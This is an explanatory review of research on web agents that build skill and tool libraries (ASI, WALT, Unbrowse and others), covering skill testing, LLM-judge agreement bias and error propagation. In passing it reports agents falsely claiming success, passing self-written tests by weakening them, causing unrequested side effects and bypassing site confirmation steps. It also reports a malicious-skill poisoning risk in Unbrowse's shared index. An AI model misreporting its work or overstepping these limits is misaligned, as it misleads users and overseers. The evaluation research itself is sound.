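In one task, the agent had to save a hamburger recipe but didn't call `search_recipes_by_cuisine_type`, which could have found one. The mistake is understandable, since a hamburger isn't a cuisine and the function's description gives examples such as Italian and Mexican. The library also contained `search_recipes_by_ingredients`, whose code is identical except for the parameter name. Both functions type the argument into the same search box and start the search. A single function called `search_recipes` would have covered both uses and been easier to choose.

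In another task, the user wanted gluten-free chocolate chip cookies made without nuts. The agent reasonably chose the ingredients function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts". A minus sign excludes a word on some search engines but not on Cookpad. Zheng and colleagues say the agent should have searched for "chocolate chip without nuts", although that query also leaves out "gluten-free". The function's description asks for a comma-separated list of ingredients and doesn't explain how to exclude one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that descriptions could record quirks like this.

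Functions can also become less useful when a site changes, even if they still run. Chen and colleagues tested SkillWeaver's functions on a different version or theme of each site, with the same tasks but altered navigation and page layouts. The success rate fell from 35.1% to 17.8%, though only about 2% of the function calls failed. This was the largest drop among the four skill-learning systems they tested. AWM's success rate fell from 50.1% to 41.3%.

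## How a new function is tested before it is kept

SkillWeaver kept any function that ran without an error, which let through some that did nothing useful. A stricter test is to use the function on a real task and check whether the agent completes it. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which Wang, Gandhi and colleagues released in April 2025, tests every new function this way.

ASI learns while it works through a series of user requests. When its judge accepts an attempt, the system removes any steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's notes from about 88 tokens per step to 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turns the cleaned-up attempt into Python functions of two to five steps each.

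The functions are not allowed to contain try-except blocks, which catch an error and let the program continue. This rule makes it harder for a function to fail silently, as SkillWeaver's stock-level function did.

### When the attempt already contains the answer

In one example, the agent had to count the shop reviews that mention the word "satisfied". Slightly simplified, its attempt went like this:

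```
click('Marketing')
click('All Reviews')
fill(757, 'satisfied')
click('Search')
send_msg_to_user('2')
```

The model wrote two functions from the first four steps. `open_marketing_reviews` opens the list of reviews, and `search_reviews` searches it for a given term. The second function also needs the numbers of the search box and the search button, which the agent must read from the current page before each call.

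An obvious test is to put the functions in place of the steps they cover and run the attempt again:

```
open_marketing_reviews()
search_reviews('satisfied')
send_msg_to_user('2')
```

But the last line sends "2" to the user whatever the functions do. They could open the wrong page or search for the wrong word, and the user would still get the right answer. The test would pass because the recorded attempt already contained the result.

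### Cutting off the ending

ASI avoids this by making the agent find the answer again:

1. A model rewrites the attempt so that it calls the new functions wherever they fit.
2. The system cuts every primitive action after the last function call. In the example, this removes the line that sends "2".
3. The system runs what remains on the website, and the agent continues from there with the original request. It now has to read the number of reviews from the page and send the answer itself.
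4. The system keeps the functions called in this run only if the judge accepts the whole run as a success, the run includes at least one call to a new function, and every such call changed the page.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues found that the agent doesn't always use the new functions it is offered. Giving it the same request again with those functions available would be simpler, but might not test them at all.

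The cut leaves function calls in place, so the answer could also leak through one. If the model wrote a function that sends any message passed to it, the rewritten attempt could pass it "2". The prompt therefore includes an instruction to leave answers out of the rewritten attempt, and any function that sends a message must work out the message itself.

Some bad functions could still pass. Suppose `search_reviews` searched for the wrong word. The page would change, and the agent might notice the mistake, redo the search by hand and report the right number. The run would then meet all the conditions even though the function didn't help. The test also uses the same request that produced the function, so a function could pass even if a search term is fixed in the code when it should be a parameter. If the task was to rename a page, the first attempt has already renamed it. Unless someone resets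 the site before the second run, the page will have the right name even if the function fails.

### Results on WebArena

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared ASI with the same agent without skills and with AWM's written workflows. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| WebArena site | No skills | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 32.6% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Shop management | 36.8% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
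| Forum | 36.8% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| GitLab | 26.1% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| Map | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| Tasks across several sites | 20.8% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| All tasks | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Average steps | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

ASI solved about 62 more of the 812 tasks than the agent without skills, and about 33 more than AWM. The abstract reports these as relative gains of 23.5% and 11.3%, which correspond to 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. ASI beat AWM on every site, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though the lead was only about three points on the forum and on GitLab.

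ASI also kept fewer skills than AWM. On the shopping site, the judge accepted 58 of ASI's attempts and 70 of AWM's. ASI added a skill 15.6% of the time, and AWM 31.4%. If these percentages are shares of the site's 187 tasks, about half of ASI's accepted attempts produced no function that passed the test.

### Testing skills versus calling them

Unlike AWM, ASI tests its skills and lets the agent call them as single actions. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tried four versions on the shopping site to separate the effects of these two differences.

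| What the agent receives | Tested first? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions in the prompt | No | 32.6% |
| Code in the prompt | Yes | 36.4% |
| Written instructions in the prompt | Yes | 39.0% |
| Functions it can call | Yes | 40.1% |

Code in the prompt did worse than written instructions because the agent often tried to call the functions, which weren't available as actions in that version. When the system converted the same tested skills into text, the agent did almost as well as when it could call them, with a difference of 1.1 points, or about two tasks.

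Most of ASI's advantage on this site therefore seems to come from having better skills, whether or not the agent can run them. Testing may not be the only reason the skills are better, because the tested instructions began as code and the functions had clearer boundaries than AWM's workflows, one of which combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list. No version used untested functions as actions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of testing and of writing skills as code first.

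The baseline is also uncertain. Untested instructions scored 32.6% here, the same as the agent without skills in the main results. AWM scored 34.8% on the same site in those results. Measured from AWM's score, tested instructions gained 4.2 points rather than 6.4.

### Longer tasks

Calling functions should help more when a task repeats the same procedure. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote 25 longer tasks, five for each site, such as adding five products to a shopping cart or finding driving routes to four places. They scored each attempt by the share of intermediate goals it reached.

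| Site | No skills | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 41.7% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| Shop management | 58.0% | 74.0% | 91.0% |
| Forum | 33.3% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| GitLab | 33.3% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Map | 40.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |

On average, ASI's success rate was 20.7 points higher than AWM's, and it took 15.0 steps compared with 20.6 for AWM. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.02 for success and p = 0.007 for steps).

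In one task, a user who has moved house wants to update their billing and shipping addresses. The agent without skills wandered around the site until it reached its 50-step limit. With AWM, the agent finished in 27 steps. With ASI, it needed only four, because one function opened the address settings and another filled in an address.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues chose these tasks to show the value of repeated calls, so the tasks suit ASI well. The results are good evidence that functions help with repetitive work, but weaker evidence of how often users ask for such work.

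### Tests that agents write for themselves

WALT, the tool-building system from Prabhu and colleagues, tests each tool on a set of prepared inputs rather than on one past request. This can catch mistakes that ASI's test misses, such as a fixed search term or a category missing from a menu. Most tools passed on the first attempt, but a few needed up to four, including one for commenting on a GitLab issue. However, the agent that writes a tool also writes its test inputs and can revise both after a failure, so it could pass by making the test easier.

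The system in *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes skills for tasks in areas such as software, office work and cybersecurity. A separate model session writes the tests, using facts from public documentation, such as the known number of rows in a dataset. To keep answers from leaking in, the system filters its web searches to exclude the benchmark's name and anything else that could lead to the hidden tests.

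In a sample of 15 tasks, the system's own tests covered 88.9% of what the benchmark's tests checked. But passing them was only weak evidence of success. Of 84 cases, 58 passed the system's tests, and 25 of those 58 earned no reward on the benchmark's tests. Passing raised the chance of earning any reward from 49% to 57%.

Even so, adding the tests raised the score on a social reasoning benchmark from 74.5% to 80.8%. But the full system's score fell from 82.7% with three rounds of revision to 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds fitted the skills too closely to the system's own tests.

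### Judges that accept failures

ASI's test depends on a language model that judges another model's work without being given the right answer. In the review example, the judge has to decide from the agent's actions, the final page and the agent's message whether "2" is correct. It may still be wrong, even though it is prompted to be strict and to look for missing steps, such as sorting a list before naming the top items.

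Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found in *Let's Think in Two Steps* that such judges are too willing to accept what an agent has done, which they call agreement bias. They tested 14 model set-ups on about 1,300 attempts from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The judges accepted between 22% and 66% of the failed attempts. GPT-5 was the best judge and Gemini 2.5 Lite the worst.

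In one case, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the agent's attempt supported. This kind of mistake could make ASI's remedy fail. Cutting the final "2" forces the agent to produce a new answer, but that only helps if the judge notices when the agent has guessed.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of judges' errors. In one, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never bought it, and the judge wrote that the agent had completed the purchase. In another, the agent repeatedly tried and failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

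Andrade and colleagues still found the bias when they hid the agent's text from the judges, and when the judge and the agent came from different model families. The bias was worse when judges had to choose between success and failure, as they do in ASI, than when they could also answer "partial success".

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same judge hardly helped either. Voting helps when each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong, but on failed VisualWebArena attempts, a single verdict was right only about 48% of the time.

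ASI applies its judge twice, once to the original attempt and once to the run that uses the new function. The same model judges two very similar runs, so it will probably repeat many of its mistakes. If it accepts 30% of failures, it will probably accept both runs when both failed more often than the 9% expected from independent verdicts.

### Error rates in recent work

Newer judges still make many mistakes, and the strictest ones reject many good attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared its own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older ones on 106 human-labelled attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges based on Gemini 3 Flash, using OSWorld's own checker as the reference.

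| Judge | Benchmark | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | Online-Mind2Web | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Online-Mind2Web | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Online-Mind2Web | 8% | 31% |
| Single-pass judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | OSWorld | 28% | 25% |
| VeriCUA (Gemini 3 Flash) | OSWorld | 14% | 29% |

On a second set of 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of the failed attempts as successes, while WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% and WebJudge 22%. Rosset and colleagues labelled that set in-house, so the 8% based on outside annotators' labels is probably more reliable.

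Adding WALT's version of WebJudge, based on GPT-5-mini, to an agent without tools raised its success rate on the VisualWebArena classifieds site from 57.5% to 59.4%, but also lengthened the average attempt from 8.9 steps to 11.0.

A stronger model can make a judge stricter without making it much better. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, the share of failures it accepted on the in-house set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

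An agent building a skill library could benefit from a test that rejects some successful attempts if it also accepts fewer failed ones. Accepting a failed attempt can put a bad function in the library, while rejecting a successful one loses a single chance to learn, and a similar task may come up later.

How many of the accepted attempts are really failures also depends on the agent. Let s be the agent's success rate, t the share of successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of failures among the accepted attempts is then

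(1 − s)f / (st + (1 − s)f)

In the tests by Andrade and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted 86% of successful attempts and 22% of failed ones. At those rates, a weak agent would learn from less reliable attempts than a strong one, even though it has more to learn. If an agent solves 32.7% of its tasks, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without skills, about 34% of the accepted attempts would be failures. If it solves 70%, only about 10% would be.

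Measurements on web tasks are in a similar range. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 attempts and compared 12 judges against those labels. Even with the best judge, 30% of the accepted attempts were failures.

### Getting better verdicts

One remedy is to have the judge model describe a good attempt before it sees the actual one. Andrade and colleagues first show the model only the task and the opening screenshot and ask what the agent should do. The model then judges the full attempt with its earlier answer included in the prompt. With this method, GPT-5 accepted 13% of failed attempts instead of 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 24% instead of 45%. However, Gemini also rejected 12% of successful attempts instead of 6%.

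The Universal Verifier likewise writes its list of requirements from the task alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, to avoid missing a mistake that appears on only one page of a long attempt.

Better verdicts can also improve what an agent learns. Andrade and colleagues had an agent write reflections on its failures and retry the VisualWebArena tasks. When the benchmark's checker identified its failures, the agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. It gained up to 10 points with the two-step judge, but soon stopped improving with an ordinary judge. ASI relies on the same kind of verdict, although it learns functions rather than written reflections.

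Another approach is to collect evidence beyond the attempt itself. When an agent reports that it has finished, VeriCUA checks that claim. It can open files and query databases to see whether a change was saved, and it can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear, as it did in 22% of cases on OSWorld.

This works less well when the judge has only a recording. VeriCUA agreed with the reference labels on 82.7% of recorded WebArena attempts, compared with 79.6% for a single-pass judge. Outsiders can't query a live site's database, but a judge could still reload a page or open the order history to see whether a change was saved.

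### When a wrong lesson enters the library

A library can fill with lessons from failed attempts if those attempts are wrongly judged successful. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* examined the memories that ReasoningBank, which stores general advice, had collected on WebArena's shopping tasks. With Gemini as the model, 52.9% of the memories labelled as successes came from attempts that had failed the benchmark's checker. With GPT, the figure was 59.5%.

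Some of those attempts may really have succeeded. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' official checkers counted only 56% of the successes that experts identified. One WebArena checker accepted only "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. The true share of bad memories is probably lower than 53–60%, but could still be large.

The agents also relied heavily on these memories, referring to at least one in more than 95% of attempts with Gemini and more than 75% with GPT. Ouyang and colleagues, who built ReasoningBank, list the reliance on a model's verdicts as a limitation, although they think their results show that the system can tolerate some errors. Errors may be easier to tolerate in advice, which an agent can ignore, than in functions.

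*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) directly measured how wrong skills affect an agent. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then tried 30 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. It solved 23% without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is only about one task, so the wrong skills may have done little harm themselves. The larger loss was the improvement that correct skills would have brought.

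That experiment kept the library fixed. In a growing library, a bad skill can lead to a bad attempt, which the judge may accept and turn into another bad skill. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this error propagation. In its tests with a driving agent, performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs when the initial memory contained added errors, even if the agent stored nothing new.

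*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a system can correct such errors only with a signal that doesn't share the original judge's bias. A similar model may not provide one, since both models can label the same false claim as true. Checking whether an order appears in the account's order history would be more independent.

### Reaching the goal without side effects

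An attempt can reach its goal and also have side effects the user didn't want. Lù and colleagues asked their experts about these separately, giving the example of an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for one. Their GPT-4o mini judge was very poor at spotting side effects, and only about 7% of the attempts it flagged had any.

Rosset and colleagues point out that a list of requirements written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong. Their judge therefore separately checks the attempt for actions nobody requested. If the agent buys the right product but adds a warranty, the judge will usually count the attempt as a failure.

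*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an even stricter filter for selecting attempts to train a model. Three separate checks assess whether the agent did the task correctly, did it efficiently, and should have consulted the user. The last check rejects an attempt if the agent made up personal details or went past a critical point, such as a purchase, without approval.

ASI has no separate check for side effects. Its judge could detect one, but its instructions cover only whether the agent completed the task. Some side effects can't show up when the agent repeats the original request. For example, a function that searches for a product and adds it to a wish list is correct if the user asked for both. If the agent later calls the function only to look up a price, adding the product becomes a side effect.

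Like SkillWeaver's checkout test, ASI's test can cause side effects, because the agent repeats the task. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tried ASI on live websites, they gave it only requests for information.

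## Replacing clicks with URLs and internal endpoints

The functions that ASI and SkillWeaver write still click through a website, so the browser loads every page along the way. Much of that clicking only builds a request to the site's server. An agent that works out what the request looks like can send it directly.

WALT replaces clicks with URLs. Prabhu and colleagues at Salesforce released it in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Unbrowse, from April 2026, goes further and calls the internal endpoints behind the pages.

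### How WALT builds a tool

WALT builds its tools before it receives any tasks. A browser agent explores the site and proposes things a logged-in user might want to do, such as searching listings or posting a comment. Each proposal includes a starting URL, the relevant parts of the page and a goal. Prabhu and colleagues prompt the agent to propose at least 10 to 20 varied tools and to include only functions that exist on the site. They contrast this approach with SkillWeaver, whose model has to guess what might be useful.

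Each proposal then goes through five stages:

1. The browser agent demonstrates the task on the site. The system records its actions, any changes in the address, and several ways to find each button or field.
2. A second agent turns the record into a script, in which some steps may need a language model.
3. The second agent goes over the script again and tries URL promotion wherever an address might do the work of several steps.
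4. It writes an input schema, which lists the tool's parameters, the values each one accepts and which ones are optional.
5. A fresh browser agent runs the tool on test inputs. If a test fails, the error goes back to the second agent, which can change the script or the schema.

On the classifieds site, the browser agent demonstrated a search for "bicycle" in the bikes category. The results page's URL contained the search term and a number for the category, so the schema has to translate category names into numbers (bikes are 7, boats are 8, and cars and trucks are 10). When a test showed that a category was missing, the agent added it.

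The finished tool, `search_listings`, takes a search term of at least four characters and, optionally, a category, a price range and a requirement that listings have pictures. Prabhu and colleagues describe a script that opens the search page, then opens a URL containing something like `sPattern=blue+kayak&sCategory=8`. The agent can call the tool from any page.

A URL that replaces interface steps can fail without showing an error. If the schema had the wrong number for boats, the site might return a normal-looking page of bicycles. WALT tests for such mismatches, and the second agent can go back to the interface steps if the URL doesn't produce the same result.

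### An objective that favours skipping pages

Prabhu and colleagues describe the aim of tool construction as minimising

FailRate + StepCount + AgenticRatio

FailRate is the share of test inputs on which the tool fails. StepCount is the number of basic operations it performs. AgenticRatio is the share of its steps that need a language model.

To find the cheapest blue kayak through the interface, an agent might click the search box, type "blue kayak", open the category menu, choose "Boats", press the search button, open the sort menu, choose the lowest price and scroll through the results. A search tool replaces these eight steps with one call.

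The objective applies to the script behind that call. Here is how it would score four possible scripts:

| Script | FailRate | StepCount | AgenticRatio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed interface steps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Eight steps, one of which needs a model | 0 | 8 | 0.125 | 8.125 |
| Two steps that open addresses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One address that never works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

FailRate and AgenticRatio can't exceed 1, but StepCount has no upper limit, so a route that skips pages will almost always score better than one that clicks through them. URL promotion can also lower AgenticRatio, because the script may no longer need to open a menu that only a model can handle.

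Taken literally, the sum would give the broken address in the last row as good a score as the working two-step script, and a better one than the working eight-step script. WALT avoids this because its published algorithm never computes the sum. It promotes the steps it can, runs the tests and keeps the first version that passes. Passing is therefore required, and the preference for short scripts comes from the prompt's instruction to use addresses where possible, then fixed interface steps, and a model only as a last resort.

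The single kayak call is also a simplification. On the classifieds site, WALT built separate tools for searching and sorting, and the successful attempts that Prabhu and colleagues show took two to five calls. The agent still has to look through the results for a blue kayak.

### WALT's results

WALT solved 52.9% of the tasks on VisualWebArena, and the best earlier system in that comparison, from Andrade and colleagues, solved 50.2%. On WebArena, WALT solved 50.1% and ASI solved 40.4%.

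WALT's lead over ASI doesn't show that promoted URLs are better than functions that click, because WALT plans with GPT-5 and ASI used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the paper's text, WALT leads on five of WebArena's six task groups and ties on the sixth. But in the paper's table, it leads on four, ties with ASI on tasks that span several sites, and scores 48.5% on the forum tasks, below ASI, AWM and SkillWeaver.

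Besides its tools, WALT has a parser that presents a page's text and images together and an external verifier that checks the agent's work. An experiment on the VisualWebArena classifieds site measures the effect of the tools separately from the rest of the system. All the rows below use GPT-5-mini.

| What the agent has | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three additions | 57.5% | 8.9 |
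| Tools | 61.5% | 6.5 |
| Parser | 59.0% | 7.5 |
| Verifier | 59.4% | 11.0 |
| Tools, parser and verifier | 64.1% | 7.0 |
| Tools built from human demonstrations | 66.0% | 7.4 |

The tools alone raised the success rate by four points, or about nine of the site's 234 tasks, and reduced the number of steps by 27%. A gain of nine tasks could be luck, but the tools also raised the success rates of GPT-4.1 (by 1.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 2.7 points), and all three models took fewer steps with them. The reduction in steps is the firmer result, although a tool call counts as one step even when its script clicks many times.

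The agent scored 61.5% with WALT's tools alone and 66.0% with tools from human demonstrations, so WALT's tools gave about half the benefit of the human ones. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that WALT recovers most of what a person could provide, but they compare the 66.0% with the full system's 64.1%. That comparison is less fair because the full system also had the parser and the verifier, which the agent with human-demonstrated tools lacked.

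The classifieds site needed only nine tools, three of which relied on a model for one step. The agent called `search_listings` 262 times during the test, and nearly all tool calls worked. In one failed task, the agent had to find the most expensive boat pictured on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. It found expensive boats but couldn't reliably submit the rating, because the library had no tool for that.

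Lou and colleagues later asked whether tools give web agents consistent gains, because many earlier conclusions came from experiments that were small or hard to compare.

### WALT on live websites

The ICLR version adds a test on Online-Mind2Web, in which WALT built 252 working tools for 139 real websites. Prabhu and colleagues report that these tools raised the success rate by 20.5% relative to an agent without tools, or about eight percentage points (from 42.9% to 51.2%).

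Those rates cover only 238 of the 300 tasks. The other 62 failed because a site detected the bot or didn't respond in time. Counting those 62 as failures for both agents would give success rates of about 34% without tools and 41% with tools.

URL promotion also has limits, since on many real sites an agent evidently can't reduce a useful function to a URL. Prabhu and colleagues report that about 32% of the tools relied on promoted URLs, 15% on fixed interface steps and 24% on steps that need a model, while the remaining 29% mixed these methods.

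Each tool cost about $1.67 to build, and each task about $0.12 to run. The tools cut the average attempt from 10.8 steps to 8.2. If cost is proportional to steps, that saves three or four cents per task, and a tool would need roughly 45 to 60 uses to pay for itself. A company that searches the same site all day would easily reach that number, but an occasional visitor might not. The lower estimate of about 14 uses seems to come from dividing the cost of building a tool by the full cost of running a task, which would be right only if each use saved that full cost.

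### Calling the server behind the page

A promoted URL still loads a web page, which the agent then has to read. Unbrowse tries to avoid loading the page as well. As an agent browses through it, Unbrowse records the network traffic and looks for requests that return data.

Most of the requests a page makes are irrelevant, such as those for fonts, advertising and analytics. Unbrowse filters them by response type, address pattern and request method. A response in JSON or XML, two common formats for structured data, suggests a useful endpoint. So does a POST, PUT or PATCH request, which a browser typically sends to submit or change something.

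Unbrowse uses the remaining requests to infer each endpoint's address, parameters and response structure, and whether it needs a login. It packages this as a skill with documentation and a small program that calls the endpoint. The skill goes into a shared index, so agents can use endpoints that other users' agents discovered. Login details stay encrypted on the user's computer. Tham and colleagues report that the index covers more than 500 domains and about 10,000 endpoints.

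When an agent makes a request, Unbrowse first checks the skills saved locally, then the shared index. If neither has a suitable call, or if a stored call fails, it opens a browser, completes the request there and learns from the new traffic.

Unbrowse tests skills less strictly than ASI or WALT. Before publication, it checks that a skill's description is complete and has the right structure, but it doesn't call the endpoint, so an agent could publish a parameter that it misunderstood. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could publish a skill that passes the checks and later sends users' requests to a malicious server. They leave a fuller defence to future work.

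### What Unbrowse's speed test measured

Tham and colleagues timed Unbrowse on 94 domains. Stored calls averaged 950 milliseconds, compared with 3,404 for browser automation, and were faster on every domain. The medians were 630 and 3,402 milliseconds.

The browser in this comparison ran a prepared Playwright script instead of a web agent. The script already specified where to find the answer on each page, so the test measures the time it takes to load and display a page. A language model that had to read the page and choose each click would have been slower, so Unbrowse's advantage over a web agent is probably larger than the test shows.

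Other choices favoured Unbrowse. All 94 domains came from its own index, and each measurement followed two warm-up runs. The test also excluded tasks where the two methods didn't return equivalent data. It therefore doesn't measure how often Unbrowse would find the right endpoint for a new request, or how often a stored call would return the wrong information.

Tham's employer, Unbrowse AI, has a commercial interest in the result. The system charges a fee for each search of the shared index and for installing a skill, and about 10% of the installation fee goes to the platform. The paper argues that an agent should pay only if

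total fees < cost of finding the route again in a browser

It estimates that using the browser costs $0.10 to $0.53 per task, while a skill costs $0.005 to $0.02 to install once and each search costs up to $0.005. The browser estimate assumes an expensive model, at $15 per million input tokens, so the saving would be smaller with a cheaper one.

The first visit to a site is much slower than a stored call. On 20 domains that weren't in the index, discovering and publishing a skill took 12.4 seconds on average and 22 seconds at the 90th percentile. Discovery worked on 18 of them. On the other two, Unbrowse found no usable endpoint and extracted the information from the page instead.

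The number of later calls needed to make up for a slow start is

(discovery time − browser time) / (browser time − stored-call time)

With the average times, this is (12.4 − 3.4) / (3.4 − 0.95), or about 3.7, which is within the paper's estimate of three to five uses. With a discovery time of 22 seconds, it would be nearly eight.

Every task in the test was to look up information, such as the current weather or the number of stars on a GitHub project, and none involved placing an order or editing a record. Lookups are easier because an agent can usually repeat them without changing anything. An agent that sends a change directly to an endpoint would also skip any error checks or confirmation step in the site's form.

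The speed-up was also smaller on sites that guard against automated requests. The median was 6.8 times on domains with no significant bot detection and 2.1 times on heavily protected ones. No site in the test blocked all traffic from outside a browser, which would make stored calls fail entirely. Even where these calls work, the site's owner may not allow them.

### Finding endpoints in mixed traffic

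With Unbrowse, it is clear which site the browser is visiting. Telling requests apart is harder for software that monitors a company's whole network, because requests from many applications arrive together. For example, `/account/info/get` and `/accounting/info/gen` look similar, but one might belong to a user's profile and the other to the finance department.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *APISENSOR*, present a system for this situation. It first removes requests for pages, images and other files. It then scores each remaining request on features such as its method, the depth of its path and whether it contains JSON. The score z becomes

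p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the system discards requests with p below 0.01. This low threshold removes only the most obvious outliers. The system also strips out domain names and anything after a question mark, so that small differences between addresses don't hide the pattern they share.

The system then finds that pattern by comparing paths piece by piece and replacing any piece that takes many different values with `*`. For example, `/api/v1/items/123` and `/api/v1/items/456` become `/api/v1/items/*`.

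Requests with the same pattern can do different things, so the system compares their parameters and the size and structure of the data they send. It then links the most similar requests in a graph and divides the graph into groups. Each group should correspond to one function of the application.

Yang and colleagues tested APISensor on more than 10,000 requests from six open-source applications, which together had 199 known endpoints. When each application's traffic was kept separate, an average of 95.9% of the endpoints it reported were real (precision), and it found an average of 94.4% of the real ones (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 94.9%. Yang and colleagues write that APISensor had the best F1 score on every application, but their table shows other methods ahead on two of the six.

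APISensor's advantage was clearer on mixed traffic, where its precision was 98.3% and its recall 84.9%, for an F1 score of 91.1%. The next best method, with an F1 score of 81.9%, found more of the real endpoints, but nearly 30% of those it reported were wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed APISensor's cleaning stage, its precision on mixed traffic fell to 32.6%.

For an agent, high precision is probably worth some missed endpoints. An agent can still use the website without knowing about an endpoint, but a false endpoint could waste several attempts. Yang and colleagues didn't give the results to an agent, so the test doesn't show whether a map of endpoints helps agents complete more tasks. A list of addresses also leaves out much of what an agent needs to know, including what each parameter means.

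This kind of method can't find an endpoint that nobody used while traffic was being recorded. People produced the test traffic by clicking around the applications, so the traffic could easily miss functions that need a special role or a rare sequence of steps.

One application in the test was Dify, a platform for building software with language models. APISensor found several working endpoints that were missing from Dify's official reference, including one for managing an app's API keys. A Dify collaborator confirmed that the reference no longer matched the software. These endpoints were undocumented because of neglect, but an owner may also leave one out on purpose, and an agent can't tell from the traffic which is the case.

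### Agents with documented APIs

An agent doesn't have to discover endpoints if the site's owner has already described them. In 2024, Song and colleagues ran three GPT-4o agents on WebArena. One could only browse, one could only write Python code to call APIs, and a hybrid could choose between the two at each step.

| WebArena site | API endpoints | Browsing | API only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
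| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop management | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

Using APIs alone nearly doubled the overall success rate, and the hybrid agent, which could also use a browser, did better still. The browser helped mainly on shop management and the forum, where the APIs lacked important functions, and made almost no difference on GitLab, the map and the shop.

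In one shop management task, an agent had to delete all the negative reviews of a product. No endpoint could list or delete reviews, and browsing alone took too many steps. The hybrid agent used the API to get the product's URL, then opened the page and deleted the reviews.

Letting the agent choose between API calls and browsing could also hurt performance. One GitLab task was to find the email address of a project's most active contributor. The API-only agent needed one call, but the hybrid agent tried to count commits in the browser and ran out of steps.

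The quality of the API greatly affected the results. The forum originally had only 18 endpoints, and the API-only agent solved 9.4% of its tasks. Song and colleagues then wrote 13 more to imitate the real Reddit's API, including one for voting on posts, and the agent's score doubled to 18.9%. They did this without looking at the test tasks, but the forum results still partly reflect their own improvements to the API.

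In a sample of 100 tasks, half were impossible with the APIs alone. The API-only agent solved 33 of the other 50, averaging 2.1 calls per task across those 50. But it cost about $1.20 per task, compared with $0.10 for the browsing agent, largely because its prompts had to include long lists of endpoints and their documentation.

### The comparison with newer models

By 2026, much of the accuracy gap had closed and the difference in cost had reversed. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared browser agents with agents that called APIs from a command line on 729 tasks in GitLab, ERPNext (a business system) and ServiceNow (a platform for managing company services). The researchers work for ServiceNow.

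| Model | Browser | Cost per task | API | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

Three of the four models were about equally successful with either method, while Gemini did clearly better with the API. But using the browser cost two to eight times as much, because the model had to process long page outlines and screenshots. The API agent had no documentation in this comparison, so it avoided the long prompts of 2024. It relied on the model's prior knowledge and the server's responses.

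These results weaken the argument that agents need APIs because they can't handle web pages. The stronger argument now is that APIs are cheaper.

They also weaken the case for a fixed set of functions. Bechard and colleagues tested a third kind of agent, which could use only ready-made API tools. On ServiceNow, it had 83 narrow tools and solved at most 18.5% of the tasks, while the agents that wrote their own API calls solved at least 73.6%. Replacing the narrow tools with one general tool for making any API call closed most of the gap. WALT's tools are also narrow, but its agent can still click when none of them fits.

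The API agent failed at some tasks that were easy in a browser. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which the browser agent did in two clicks. The API agent found what looked like the right endpoint and received a response that normally means success, but nothing had changed, because the function depends on cookies stored in the browser. A stored call to such an endpoint could pass a test that checks only for errors.

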